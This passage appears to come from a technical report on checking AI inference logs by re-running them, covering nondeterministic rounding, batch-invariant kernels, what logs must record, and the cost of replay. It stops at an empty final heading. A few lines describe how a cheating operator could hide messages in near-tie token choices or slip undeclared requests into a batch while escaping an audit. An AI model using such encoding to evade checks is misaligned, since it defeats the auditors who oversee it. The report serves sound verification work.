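So far the example log has been one long piece of text, but in practice, logs of a million tokens come mostly from agents, which write code or use other tools over many steps. An agent sends the model a request, runs the tool call in the model's output, and sends a new request with the result. Each request contains the previous request's input and output, as SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains. A *session* is the whole chain of requests.

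The operator processes most of this text only once because it reuses its KV cache. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX v1.0 methodology* describes a benchmark built from real coding sessions and includes an illustrative session of 20 requests. By the last request, the context has grown to 236,500 tokens. The cache already covers 234,900 of these, so the operator prefills 1,600 and generates 390. In the traces behind the benchmark, the median request has about 140,000 input tokens, and a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of them.

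If the auditor picks that last request at random, the auditor has no cache and must compute everything from the first token. On the example model, checking the 390 output tokens takes about 3.2 seconds of rack time and about 80 times as many operations as the operator needed for the same request.

Yang and colleagues found that prefill for a 128,000-token context on 32 H100s took 11.5 seconds with an empty cache and 0.9 seconds when 99% of the context was already cached. An auditor could get a similar saving by asking the operator for its stored cache, but it would be trusting numbers it hadn't computed. An operator that had run a different model could hand over that model's cache or a doctored one.

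Published speeds for agent workloads can mislead an auditor for the same reason. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Chip comparison* lists 82,770 tokens per second for each GB300 chip on coding sessions, which would get a rack through a million tokens in under a fifth of a second. Most of the tokens in that figure came from the cache. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, so computing 82,770 tokens per second from scratch would take 8.1 petaFLOP/s for the weights alone, well over the chip's 8-bit peak of 5 petaFLOP/s.

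The auditor can avoid the repeated work by checking the whole session at once. If each request only adds text to the end of the previous one, the final context contains every earlier answer, preceded by the same text as when the model wrote it. One pass over the final context and the last answer therefore checks every answer in the session. In the 20-request example, checking all 20 answers takes 3.2 seconds, the same as checking the last one alone.

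The cache served 92.6% of the session's input tokens. If the other 7.4% were all new text, 20 separate checks would process about 13 times as many input tokens as a single pass. For the example log, a single pass checks 100,000 output tokens in 34 seconds. Checking only a typical last answer of 444 tokens would take almost as long.

Many agents hand parts of a job to subagents, which have their own contexts, and 44% of the sessions in the benchmark include subagents. Each subagent's context needs a separate pass, but the auditor can reuse its own cache for any opening text the contexts share, such as a system prompt and tool definitions.

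Long sessions may also go through *compaction*, in which the agent's software replaces old text with a summary to free up space. This changes the context, so the auditor has to start a new pass after each compaction. Splitting the work into shorter passes can reduce the total time. The example rack takes about 12 seconds to run five passes of 200,000 tokens, but 34 seconds to run one pass of a million, because attention requires much less compute over shorter contexts.

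Logs are harder to check when the model's reasoning has been dropped. Some services have a model reason before it answers, then remove that reasoning from the context of later requests. The model wrote the answer with the reasoning in context, but wrote everything after the answer without it. The auditor therefore has to process the answer twice, once after the reasoning to check it, and once without the reasoning as context for what follows. If the software can branch from a shared cache, the second copy adds at most 100,000 tokens to the example log's million, and fewer if much of the output is reasoning.

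In all these cases, the auditor needs to know the model's exact input for each request. A transcript of what the user saw isn't enough, because it may leave out the reasoning, the summaries and the subagents' work. If the log records the full input of every request, or each change from one request to the next, the auditor can find the shared parts itself and compute them once.

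## When must the auditor repeat the generation token by token, and what does that cost?

The one-pass check takes 34 seconds for the example log, but it doesn't round numbers exactly as the operator's chips did. That is fine if the auditor accepts small differences. An auditor who wants every bit to match usually has to replay decode step by step. At best, this takes about 90 seconds of rack time per log, plus 28 seconds to prefill the input.

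### Why one pass gives different bits

Most of a model's work is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a long sum. Chips round as they add, so a different order of addition can change the last bits. The order depends on the *kernel*, the GPU program that does the multiplication, and the software picks a kernel to suit the shape of the matrices. During prefill, as Cankaya explains, the matrix of token values has a row for every token being processed, often thousands, while during decode it has only one row per request in the batch. The two phases therefore tend to use different kernels and round differently, even with the same weights and text.

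*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) compared one-token steps with passes that handled 2 to 32 tokens at once, using one GPU and a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The wider passes did not exactly match the one-token scores at any of the 2,459 positions tested. A single pass over the whole text changed the model's top choice at only 43 of 5,253 positions, but at that rate an accurate log with 100,000 output tokens would still produce about 800 mismatches. Repeating the one-token steps reproduced the original scores exactly.

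Running one pass and then replaying only the doubtful tokens doesn't work, because the KV cache also carries rounding differences. Khan and R tried a similar shortcut while generating text several tokens at a time, recomputing a token in a one-token step whenever its top two candidates were close. When that step read a cache written by the wider passes, 58 of 100 outputs still differed from the one-token reference, compared with 61 without the shortcut. The differences disappeared only when Khan and R first rebuilt the output's part of the cache with one-token steps.

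To check the 50,000th output token exactly, the auditor has to replay the 49,999 before it. If the operator kept its cache between requests in an agent session, an exact check of a 444-token answer at the end of the session requires replaying every earlier answer.

Cankaya thinks exactness is worth having because a cheating operator could exploit a tolerance. The operator could encode a secret message in its choices between nearly tied tokens, or add unreported requests to a batch, and blame the discrepancies on rounding.

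### Software that makes one pass exact

The auditor can skip the replay if the operator's software adds numbers in the same order in both phases. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested whether existing software does this. They generated responses, ran the same tokens through prefill in a separate copy of the software, and compared the full set of scores at 384 positions. The table shows how many positions matched in every bit. FlashAttention 3 and Triton are alternative sets of attention kernels.

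| Software | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, deterministic, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

The batch-invariant and deterministic modes are supposed to give a request the same result whatever else is in its batch, but an exact one-pass check also needs prefill and decode to give the same result. With Triton kernels, SGLang's deterministic mode passed every batch test on Llama but matched at only 3 of 384 positions in the one-pass check, because it uses different algorithms for prefill and decode. Vosti, which Qin and colleagues built to avoid such differences, matched at every position on all seven models they tried. The largest had 31 billion parameters and ran on one GPU, so nobody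 has shown this for a model that fills a rack.

*DeepSeek-V4* describes kernels meant to give bit-identical results in training and inference. Training processes whole texts at once, so an auditor could check these models exactly in one pass if the match extends to decode, but the report doesn't show that it does. In the newer *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, most layers run 15 kernels during prefill and 11 during decode, so the two phases run different code, although different kernels can be written to round the same way.

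Such software can slow the operator down. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together in SGLang and got 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic result, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell to 415. Vosti decodes faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but slower than the default modes. DeepSeek reports minimal overhead, while Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% for an earlier set of batch-invariant kernels.

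The special kernels slow down all of the operator's traffic, whereas the auditor replays only a sample. If replaying a log takes about as much compute as generating it did, a 20% slowdown uses as much extra compute as replaying roughly one log in five. For a smaller sample, replay achieves exactness with less compute unless the special kernels cause almost no slowdown.

With LLM-42, the operator decodes with its usual fast kernels, then recomputes the tokens in fixed-size windows, typically of 32 to 64 tokens, before releasing them. If the two results disagree, the operator keeps the recomputed token. In principle, an auditor could repeat only the windows, which would take 1,600 to 3,100 passes for the example log's output instead of 100,000. Gond and colleagues estimate that this kind of checking is 10 to 100 times more efficient than decoding.

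The auditor could also write its own kernels that process many known tokens at once but add numbers in the same order as the operator's decode kernels, though it would need to know that order for every kernel. Cankaya has built a software emulator that reproduces a 4-billion-parameter model's GPU arithmetic bit for bit on ordinary CPUs, but he expects emulation to take at least ten times as much work.

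### Replaying one log alone

If the auditor replays only the example log and uses the whole rack for it, each decode step must read the 0.5 TB of active weights and the log's cache, which grows from 0.22 TB at the start of the output to 0.25 TB at the end. At 576 TB/s, that takes about 1.3 milliseconds per step, so the 100,000 steps need at least 127 seconds.

Real systems are much slower than this limit. SemiAnalysis examined GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion parameters, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. At 8 bits, each token requires reading about 42 GB of weights, so the server's 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second. The fastest software in the tests, TileRT, reached 340 tokens per second with an input of 8,000 tokens and 494 with an input of 1,000.

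Most of the gap comes from delays between operations. Ordinary serving software launches many kernels for each token, and each one takes time to start, finish and synchronise with the others. If the example model used 11 kernels per layer, like most layers of V4.1-Flash, it would run 1,320 kernels per token. To generate a token in 1.3 milliseconds, it would have to average less than one microsecond per kernel. TileRT avoids much of the delay by compiling the whole decode phase into one kernel that runs continuously. SemiAnalysis adds that each generation of GPUs has had two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last, but no improvement in memory latency.

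Published single-user speeds suggest how long the auditor would wait. SemiAnalysis measured between 53 and 285 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB200 and GB300 racks. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives a top speed of 423 tokens per second for Kimi K3. The cloud company Lambda ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200 GPUs with 32 requests at a time, and each request received a token about every 103 milliseconds, or about 10 tokens per second.

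| System | Tokens per second for one request | Time for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Example model, bandwidth limit of the rack | 785 | 2 minutes |
| Kimi K3, fastest result | 423 | 4 minutes |
| GLM-5 with TileRT, eight B200s | 340 | 5 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, fastest result | 285 | 6 minutes |
| GLM-5 with ordinary software, GB300 rack | 181 | 9 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, slowest result | 53 | 31 minutes |
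| Kimi K3 on Lambda's servers | 10 | 2.9 hours |

The example model would probably be slower than the fastest of these. It has about ten times as many active parameters as GLM-5 or V4-Pro, and its 120 layers are about twice as many as V4-Pro has. Some of the measured systems also used speculative decoding to generate tokens faster.

The eight-GPU server that can finish the one-pass check in under six minutes would take nearly six days to regenerate 100,000 tokens one at a time. It is too small to hold the model, so it would have to load the active weights again for every token, and reading 0.5 TB at 100 GB per second takes five seconds.

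### Replaying 40 logs at once

The auditor can use the rack far more efficiently by replaying many logs together. The rack can hold the example model's weights and about 40 example logs, which together take up 19.8 TB of its 20 TB of memory. Because different tokens need different experts, the 40 logs together need nearly all the weights at every step. With the average cache size, each step reads about 19.3 TB, which takes 34 milliseconds and yields 40 tokens. The whole batch takes 56 minutes, or 84 seconds of rack time per log.

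In practice, 40 logs leave too little working memory. With 36, about 1.2 TB stays free and the time rises to 89 seconds per log. These figures are based on reading all the weights at every step. If tokens were routed to experts at random, each step at this batch size would skip roughly an eighth of the weights, saving a few seconds per log.

The chips spend most of each step waiting for memory, since at 40% of peak they could do the calculations in less than 3 milliseconds. A larger batch would help only up to a point, because it shares the weights between more logs but doesn't reduce the time spent reading each log's own cache, which alone is 41 seconds per log.

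Either way, the auditor has to prefill the 900,000 input tokens, which takes 28 seconds. Checking the output in one pass adds 6 seconds. Replaying the output in a batch takes about 15 times as long as checking it in one pass, partly because every decode step has to read the long log's very large cache.

SemiAnalysis' profile of the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 gives a retail price of $5.00 per GPU per hour, or $360 per hour for the 72-GPU rack, which is ten cents per second.

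| Method | Rack time per example log | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass check | 34 s | $3.40 |
| Exact replay, 36 logs together, full bandwidth | 117 s | $12 |
| Exact replay, 36 logs together, a quarter of bandwidth | 384 s | $38 |
| Exact replay, one log alone, full bandwidth | 156 s | $16 |
| Exact replay, one log alone, 181 tokens per second | 580 s | $58 |

The first row already allows for chips that reach only 40% of their peak, while the full-bandwidth rows allow for no losses. Lambda's test suggests how large those losses can be. Its two servers each held half of Kimi K3's layers, so each token had to pass through both in turn. Reading all 1.6 TB of weights this way should take at most 25 milliseconds, about a quarter of the 103 milliseconds Lambda measured. Some of the delay presumably came from new requests, whose prefill interrupted the decoding of others. An auditor can avoid that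 by finishing all the prefill first, so it is pessimistic to assume that well-tuned software would reach only a quarter of peak bandwidth. On these figures, repeating the generation token by token takes between 3 and 11 times as much chip time as a one-pass check.

Compressed caches narrow the gap in time between token-by-token replay and a one-pass check. If the example model compressed its cache as DeepSeek-V4 does, the rack could hold nearly 900 logs beside the weights. At full bandwidth, the replay would then take less than 4 seconds per log, plus about 7 for prefill, compared with 8 seconds in total for a one-pass check of the same model. But the auditor would need to collect hundreds of long logs to fill the batch, and the batch would still take most of an hour.

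### How speculative decoding changes the replay

The calculations so far assume that the operator generated one token per step. With speculative decoding, each step covers a short block of drafted tokens, usually 2 to 8 according to Gond and colleagues. *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents* (2026) describes set-ups with blocks of eight positions for GLM-5.3 and six for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

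If the operator checked drafted tokens in blocks, an auditor who replays the log one token at a time will use the wrong matrix shapes. In Khan and R's tests, checking four drafted tokens per pass changed 60% of 150 outputs compared with one-token decoding, even though each output was only 128 tokens long. The auditor therefore needs to know how many tokens were in each of the operator's blocks.

The auditor probably doesn't need the operator's drafting model, though. Khan and R also ran every step at a fixed width of five, putting filler tokens in any slots without a draft. The outputs were the same with and without drafts on all 100 prompts. This suggests that the output depends on the width of the block but not on the rejected guesses in it.

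If that holds for the operator's software, the auditor can use the logged answer as a perfect draft. Every block then contains only correct tokens, so a replay in blocks of six needs 16,700 steps instead of 100,000. For 36 logs at full bandwidth, decode time falls from 89 seconds per log to about 15. Including prefill, an exact replay would take 43 seconds, only 9 more than the one-pass check.

This saving depends on a token getting the same rounding in any slot of the block. Gond and colleagues found this property in most of the kernels they examined, but not in one common method of adding up results from several GPUs. If the slot affects the rounding, the auditor has to repeat the operator's blocks exactly, starting each at the same token. With three accepted tokens per step, that would take about 30 seconds per log.

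With some software, an auditor cannot replay a generation exactly from an ordinary log. *SplitVerify* (2026) describes a system that divides the attention computation between CPU and GPU according to how quickly each is working. In one configuration, three runs gave the same 256-token output on only 20% to 56% of prompts. Every disagreement with standard decoding began at a near tie between the top two tokens, so the results were sound. However, the auditor would need a record of each split to reproduce them.

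### Separate machines and many racks

Large operators often run prefill on one group of GPUs and decode on another. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX*, the most competitive NVIDIA setups for that model all do this. The two groups may use different numbers of GPUs and different software. TileRT, for example, handles only decode and leaves prefill to vLLM. For an exact replay, the auditor has to compute the input's cache the same way the prefill group did, then pass it to a copy of the decode setup.

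Running prefill and decode separately takes little extra hardware or time. The auditor can use one group of machines for both by prefilling all its logs before it starts decoding. If it uses separate machines, moving the example log's 0.22 TB input cache takes about 2 seconds over a single GPU's network link, which NVIDIA lists at 800 gigabits per second. Separation simplifies the records a little. Cankaya notes that when prefill and decode share a pass, the log also has to show which requests were in which phase and how long each one was.

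Operators may spread a model's experts over several racks to make room for more requests. Four of the example racks sharing one copy of the weights could decode about 265 of the example logs at once, and the rack time per log would fall from 89 seconds to 47. The slower network between racks would reduce that gain, which is one reason to keep the experts within a single 72-GPU rack where possible.

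To repeat this layout exactly, the auditor may need all four racks at once, because the weights and caches would take about 75 TB, far more than one rack can hold. Karvonen and colleagues point out that some systems limit how many tokens each expert in a mixture-of-experts model accepts, so a request's result may also depend on the other requests processed with it. In that case, the auditor would have to replay all 265 logs to check one of them.

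The auditor has more freedom when the operator divides the model across GPUs by layers, because it can divide the layers differently to suit its own machines. Cankaya ran one model with its layers on one, two and four GPUs, and the outputs were identical. Each GPU passes finished numbers to the next, so the split doesn't change any sum.

### Why the auditor can afford to be slow

With 36 logs in the rack, each receives about 31 tokens per second. An operator has customers waiting, and many of them would pay for faster output. SemiAnalysis compares the choice between total output and speed per user to one between a bus and a race car. In one set-up, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. For V4-Pro, a GB300 system served about 250 sessions at 111 tokens per second each, but only about 5 at 227.

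An extra hour makes no difference to an auditor checking a log weeks after the event, so it can run enough logs at once to fill the rack and accept a slow speed for each. In the first of those set-ups, a provider that sells answers at 260 tokens per second uses about 30 times as much GPU time per token as an auditor working at 25 tokens per second.

Requiring an exact match limits this freedom, because rounding can depend on the batch size. If the operator served a request alone for speed, as TileRT does, the auditor generally has to replay it alone too. Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast services based on TileRT, so logs of requests served this way exist. If the audit accepts small numerical differences, the auditor doesn't have to match the original batch size.

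To repeat a request that was served in a batch, the auditor must run as many requests at each step as the original batch had, but the other requests don't have to be the original ones. In Cankaya's experiments, their content never affected the result. The auditor can therefore fill the batch with other logs from its sample if their batch sizes match. If it has to use short dummy requests instead, the rack still reads nearly all the weights at every step, and a single example log takes about 30 minutes, or $180. Cankaya's own cost estimate is for 50 whole batches of 64 sequences each, which need no filler requests.

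Replay will take less machine time on newer hardware, but the reduction will be smaller than NVIDIA's headline figure. NVIDIA reports that its Vera Rubin rack has up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on V4-Pro, based on its own tests, which SemiAnalysis has yet to review. That comparison is at 160 tokens per second per user, a speed at which the older rack can serve few users at once. An auditor working at a slow speed gains mainly from the newer rack's memory bandwidth, which is 2.4 times as high. The decode replay for a batch of 36 would fall from 89 seconds per log to about 37.

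## What must be recorded for a re-run to match exactly?

For an exact match, the auditor's chips must add numbers in the same order as the operator's. That order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the operator was serving at the time, as well as on the model and the text.

### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 makes 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

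GPUs do the same thing in binary. They usually keep running totals at 32 bits and round them to 16 bits or fewer for storage, and the most common 16-bit format in AI is precise to less than three decimal digits. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, though the exact sum is zero.

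Most of these differences are too small to matter, but when two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny error can swap their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different token. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request 1,000 times, with settings that always pick the top-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

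### What decides the order

A GPU has many cores that run in parallel, 132 of them on one version of the H100. A large batch gives every core whole sums to compute, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split each long sum across several cores and combine the partial totals. Attention over 1,000 earlier tokens might run as one sum of 1,000 terms or as four sums of 250, and the last bits of the two results will often differ.

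*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving software uses the batch to decide how many parts to split attention into, which settings to use for the expert layers, and how several GPUs combine their results. When the researchers changed only the load on a server running SGLang, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

A software update can also change the order of additions, because new versions bring new kernels and new rules for choosing between them. The type of chip matters because *tensor cores*, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication, add numbers in small groups whose size and order are fixed in the hardware. On NVIDIA's A100, each step adds eight products to the running total. Chips also have built-in approximations for functions such as exponentials that differ between designs.

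### Random results and repeatable ones

All of these effects produce the same rounding errors again if the auditor uses the same chip, software and batch size. In *atomic addition*, however, many cores add to one shared total as they finish, so the order of the additions varies from run to run, even on the same machine.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that the answers of AI services vary because the batch size changes with the load on the server. This kind of race was commonly blamed, but the lab argues that it isn't the cause, because the forward pass of a typical language model contains no atomic additions.

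Runs can still differ when the model handles one request at a time and always picks the top token. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B this way on an H100. With the default attention kernels from cuDNN, NVIDIA's deep-learning library, four runs of the same request gave more than one answer. At one step, a token's score fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which put another token ahead. Every run matched when they switched those kernels off, but they did not establish what inside the kernels caused the variation.

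An auditor shouldn't assume that an operator's software is repeatable, but can test it by running some requests several times on the same machine under the same conditions. If the results differ, more detailed logs won't make a re-run match exactly, so either the operator has to change the kernel or the auditor has to accept approximate matches.

### Cankaya's experiments

The best evidence that a log can hold enough for an exact match comes from Cankaya's paper on bit-exact verification. He ran unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers, another widely used package, on rented NVIDIA GPUs, without turning on any settings meant to make results repeatable. The models came from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families, with weights in 16-bit to 4-bit formats.

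Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. Cankaya compared the models' token probabilities and, in Transformers, some internal values. In the decode tests that compared different conditions, he fed every run the same tokens so that one swapped token couldn't make the runs diverge.

Repeated runs matched bit for bit when the chip model, software versions, number format and split across GPUs stayed the same, except with some integer-format kernels. The matching runs included mixture-of-experts models with contexts of about 120,000 tokens. Later runs changed one condition at a time.

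| Condition changed | Effect on the results |
|---|---|
| Another card of the same model | None |
| Layers spread over one, two or four GPUs | None |
| Text of the other requests in the batch | None |
| CUDA 12.8 to 12.9 (NVIDIA's core GPU software), on an A100 | None |
| CUDA 11.8 to 12.1, on an A100 | Internal values differed by 1–5% |
| Number of requests in the batch | Usually changed the results |
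| A100 to H100 | Changed the results |

The exception came from models with integer-format weights. Qwen 3 8B gave repeatable results in one 4-bit format. In another, GPTQ, its results were repeatable with vLLM's usual kernel but varied when Cankaya turned that kernel off, because the replacement used atomic additions. He traced the varying results of Kimi-K2-Thinking to the same step, the unpacking of 4-bit integers. Particular kernels cause the variation, not 4-bit weights themselves, so the log has to name both the kernel and the format.

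The auditor can sometimes use a different GPU product from the operator's. In a test of seven GPU products with a 7-billion-parameter model, two versions of the A100 matched each other, and so did two versions of the H100 and the newer H200. But the A40 did not match the A100, although both belong to NVIDIA's Ampere generation. The auditor therefore has to test which GPUs are interchangeable.

Replaying on a different chip design hides some kinds of cheating. Between an A100 and an H100, a false claim about the weight format caused a discrepancy more than 20 times the normal difference between the chips, but one about the batch size was indistinguishable from that normal difference.

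### How much of the batch to record

Cankaya concludes that the batch size, one whole number per forward pass, is the only item on his list that changes while the model is running. The batch size doesn't always affect the result. In decode, batches of four and five requests sometimes gave the same bits, though less often as the text grew longer. In prefill, matches became more common as the text grew longer, and above about 4,000 tokens the batch size had no effect. An operator could therefore misstate the batch size of a long prefill without causing a mismatch.

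For some models, recording one number per pass is not enough. Qin and colleagues found that whether a popular attention kernel applies a sliding window depends on the length of the longest text in the batch, and that this changes the order of addition for every request in the batch. The result for one request therefore depends on the lengths of the neighbouring requests, though still not on their words. This explains some of Gemma 3 4B's mismatches in the tests described earlier.

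The lengths also matter in simpler software that pads every request to the length of the longest. When Qi and colleagues changed the other requests in such batches, only 53% of the paired outputs matched. Recording the lengths adds little to the log because every text grows by one token per pass during ordinary decode. The operator only has to record when a request joins or leaves the batch and how long it is at that point.

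The way a server divides up a single request also affects whether a re-run matches. In Qin and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM's default settings, 49 of 90 comparisons still matched when the server prefilled the prompt in chunks of a different size. Only 3 of 14 matched when part of the prompt came from the cache. The log must therefore record the chunk boundaries and the point where the cached text ended.

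### What goes into the log

Xin and colleagues write the dependence as a formula:

output = F(prompt, seed; model, deployment, kernel settings; batch state)

In the formula, the model includes its code and weights. The deployment includes the chips, the software build and the parallel layout, and the batch state includes the other requests and any cache hits. Unless the server is batch-invariant, the auditor needs to know every term.

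The seed alone may not reproduce the random draws. If a server uses one random-number generator for the whole batch, a request's draws can depend on its slot in the batch. Newer software gives each request its own generator. For example, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a separate seed for each request in SGLang. The log must also include the temperature and any other settings that limit or reweight the choice of tokens.

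The table applies this to the example log. If a typical answer is 444 tokens long, the log's 100,000 output tokens come from about 225 requests.

| What to record | When it changes | Size for the example log |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output tokens | Every token | 3–4 MB |
| Batch size, with the lengths of joining requests | Every forward pass | About 0.2 MB |
| Seed and sampling settings | Every request | About 20 KB |
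| Prompt chunks and cache hits | Every request | A few KB |
| Width of the blocks in speculative decoding | When the operator changes it | A few bytes |
| Chip type, parallel layout for prefill and for decode, software versions, kernel settings | Every new deployment | A few KB, shared by many logs |
| Weights | Every new model version | A 32-byte hash, plus one stored copy of 10 TB |

The sizes are estimates. A token number fits in three bytes, though software often uses four. The batch size takes two bytes for each of the 100,000 decode steps. Operators that vary the width of their speculative blocks would have to record the width at each step, which adds about 0.1 MB.

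Recording the software versions in the table is not always enough to identify the kernels that ran. Some serving software times several kernels at startup and keeps the fastest, so two servers with the same software can end up with different kernels. The operator has to log the kernels that ran or switch this feature off. NVIDIA's standard matrix library also selects a kernel for each matrix shape. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in these selections, so he had to build a catalogue by querying the library one shape at a time.

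### How much storage the logs take

At a few megabytes per million tokens, even a large service needs little storage. Cankaya cites about 2 trillion tokens a day for OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many models. At four bytes per token, that is 8 TB a day, or about 3 petabytes a year. Agent sessions need far less if the log stores only what each request adds to the previous one. In the 20-request session described earlier, more than 90% of the input tokens were repeats.

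The total grows quickly if the operator also keeps the model's scores, or *logits*, for candidate tokens. Storing the 128 highest-scoring candidates at eight bytes each takes about 1 KB per token, which is 100 MB for the example log's output and 1 GB for all of its tokens. Storing every score for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens would take 256 KB per token at 16 bits, or about 26 GB for the output alone. A tenth of OpenRouter's tokens are output, by Cankaya's figures, so keeping 1 KB for each output token would take 200 TB a day, 25 times as much as storing all the tokens themselves.

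An exact match makes such records unnecessary. Cankaya proposes that the operator hash one set of internal values, such as those of the last layer at the last token. Almost any change in the earlier arithmetic alters these values, so a 32-byte hash is enough to check the whole computation. This is also stricter than comparing tokens, which often stay the same when the arithmetic differs slightly. But it works only if the re-run matches bit for bit, because comparing hashes doesn't reveal how large a difference was.

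### Emulating a GPU on ordinary processors

If the operator's chips aren't available, the auditor could use an emulator like Cankaya's, which reproduces how NVIDIA's tensor cores align, truncate and add numbers. For special functions such as exponentials, Cankaya ran the GPU instruction on every possible 32-bit input and stored the results in a 4 GB table. The emulator also combines partial sums in the same order as each kernel.

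He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a small model without mixture-of-experts layers. For the feed-forward part of a layer, the emulator matched every value computed by NVIDIA's open-source CUTLASS kernels on four types of GPU. It also matched all 71 million values he checked in an attention block at 4,000 tokens. He ran the complete model only on an A100, with texts of 32 and 250 tokens, and again found no differences.

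That is far from the example model, which has experts, 8-bit weights and a million tokens of context spread over 72 newer GPUs. Cankaya inspected the code of one mixture-of-experts model and found no arithmetic that the emulator doesn't support, but he has not emulated such a model. The emulator also did not fully match the H100 on a text of 100 tokens. NVIDIA's standard library used a proprietary kernel for one of the multiplications, and 38% of that step's results differed. The mismatch disappeared on longer texts.

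Emulation on CPUs would also be slow. Cankaya estimates that a few dozen CPUs could emulate a daily sample of 3,200 short requests, of about 6,000 tokens each, on a model with 100 billion active parameters. His formula leaves out most of the attention computation, which is reasonable for short texts. The example log alone takes more operations than the whole sample. At his assumed CPU speed and a tenfold overhead for emulation, one CPU would take about 35 days to emulate it. An emulator is therefore better suited to settling a dispute over one short log than to routine checks of long ones.

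Another approach is to make every type of chip round the same way. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents kernels that replace the tensor cores' built-in sums with only standard 32-bit instructions, which give the same result on every chip. The kernels add in an order that depends only on the matrix shapes. These instructions are much slower than tensor cores, so the method suits decode better than prefill, because chips mostly wait for memory during decode.

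### What batch-invariant kernels cost

An operator that uses batch-invariant kernels doesn't have to record the batch. Thinking Machines Lab published an early set in September 2025. Its matrix multiplication kernel uses one configuration for all shapes. Its attention kernel splits the earlier tokens into parts of a fixed size rather than a fixed number of parts, so 1,000 earlier tokens always become three sums over 256 tokens and one over 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

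Later accounts put the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels at either 20% or 5%, but the two figures measure different things. The 20% is Thinking Machines Lab's estimate for the matrix multiplication kernel alone, compared with NVIDIA's library. The slowdown was larger in its test of a whole server, where 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU took 26 seconds with ordinary vLLM, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with an improved attention kernel.

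The 5% comes from *Interaction Models*, Thinking Machines Lab's announcement of a system trained to converse in real time. It reports an overhead of less than 5% for the whole system, with newer kernels tuned for the company's own model, but doesn't describe how this was measured. For a while the new kernels were faster than the old ones because they came with quicker communication between GPUs.

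| Software | What was compared | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Matrix multiplication alone | About 20% |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Whole server, improved version | 62% more time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, by LMSYS, 2025 | Whole server | 34% on average |
| Thinking Machines Lab, newer kernels | Whole system | Under 5% |
| vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes, by Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Time per output token | 1.67 to 10.3 times as long |
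| Detent, by Xin and colleagues, 2026 | Time per output token | 4–17% |

*DeepSeek-V4* explains how DeepSeek kept the overhead "negligible" for decoding, but gives no percentage. One attention kernel handles each sequence on a single core. When that would leave cores idle at the end of a round, a second kernel spreads a sequence over several cores but adds the numbers in the same order. DeepSeek also replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own.

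Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that mismatches arise because software switches between them as the load changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that control the switching and tunes them for the expected traffic. Inference could take about four times as long with values tuned for another type of traffic. They tested Detent on four H100s with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

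Qi and colleagues instead keep the ordinary kernels and fix the shape of the batch by padding requests to set lengths. On models of up to 14 billion parameters, this increased response time by less than 1% compared with ordinary batching in PyTorch. An exact match is guaranteed only for a fixed batch size, so the auditor still has to know that size.

If batch-invariant kernels were used only for auditing, even a 5% slowdown would take more compute than replaying a small sample of logs. But operators also have a reason to adopt them for reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it has just generated and the training software recomputes the probability of each token. Xin and colleagues found that with SGLang's standard settings, the recomputed probabilities were bit-identical to the original ones for only 1% to 48% of tokens, and one training run collapsed. With Detent, they were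 identical for every token, and the run stayed stable. If labs install batch-invariant kernels to protect their training runs, auditors can use them without slowing inference further.

That benefit can include an exact one-pass check, because the trainer's results matched the server's for tokens the server had generated one at a time. Xin and colleagues showed this on four GPUs, whereas Qin and colleagues had used only one.

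Cankaya points out that batch-invariant kernels prevent auditors from inferring the batch size from the outputs, so an operator could add an undeclared request to a batch without changing the other requests' outputs. An agreement might therefore require kernels whose rounding depends on the batch size.

### Keeping old models, software and chips

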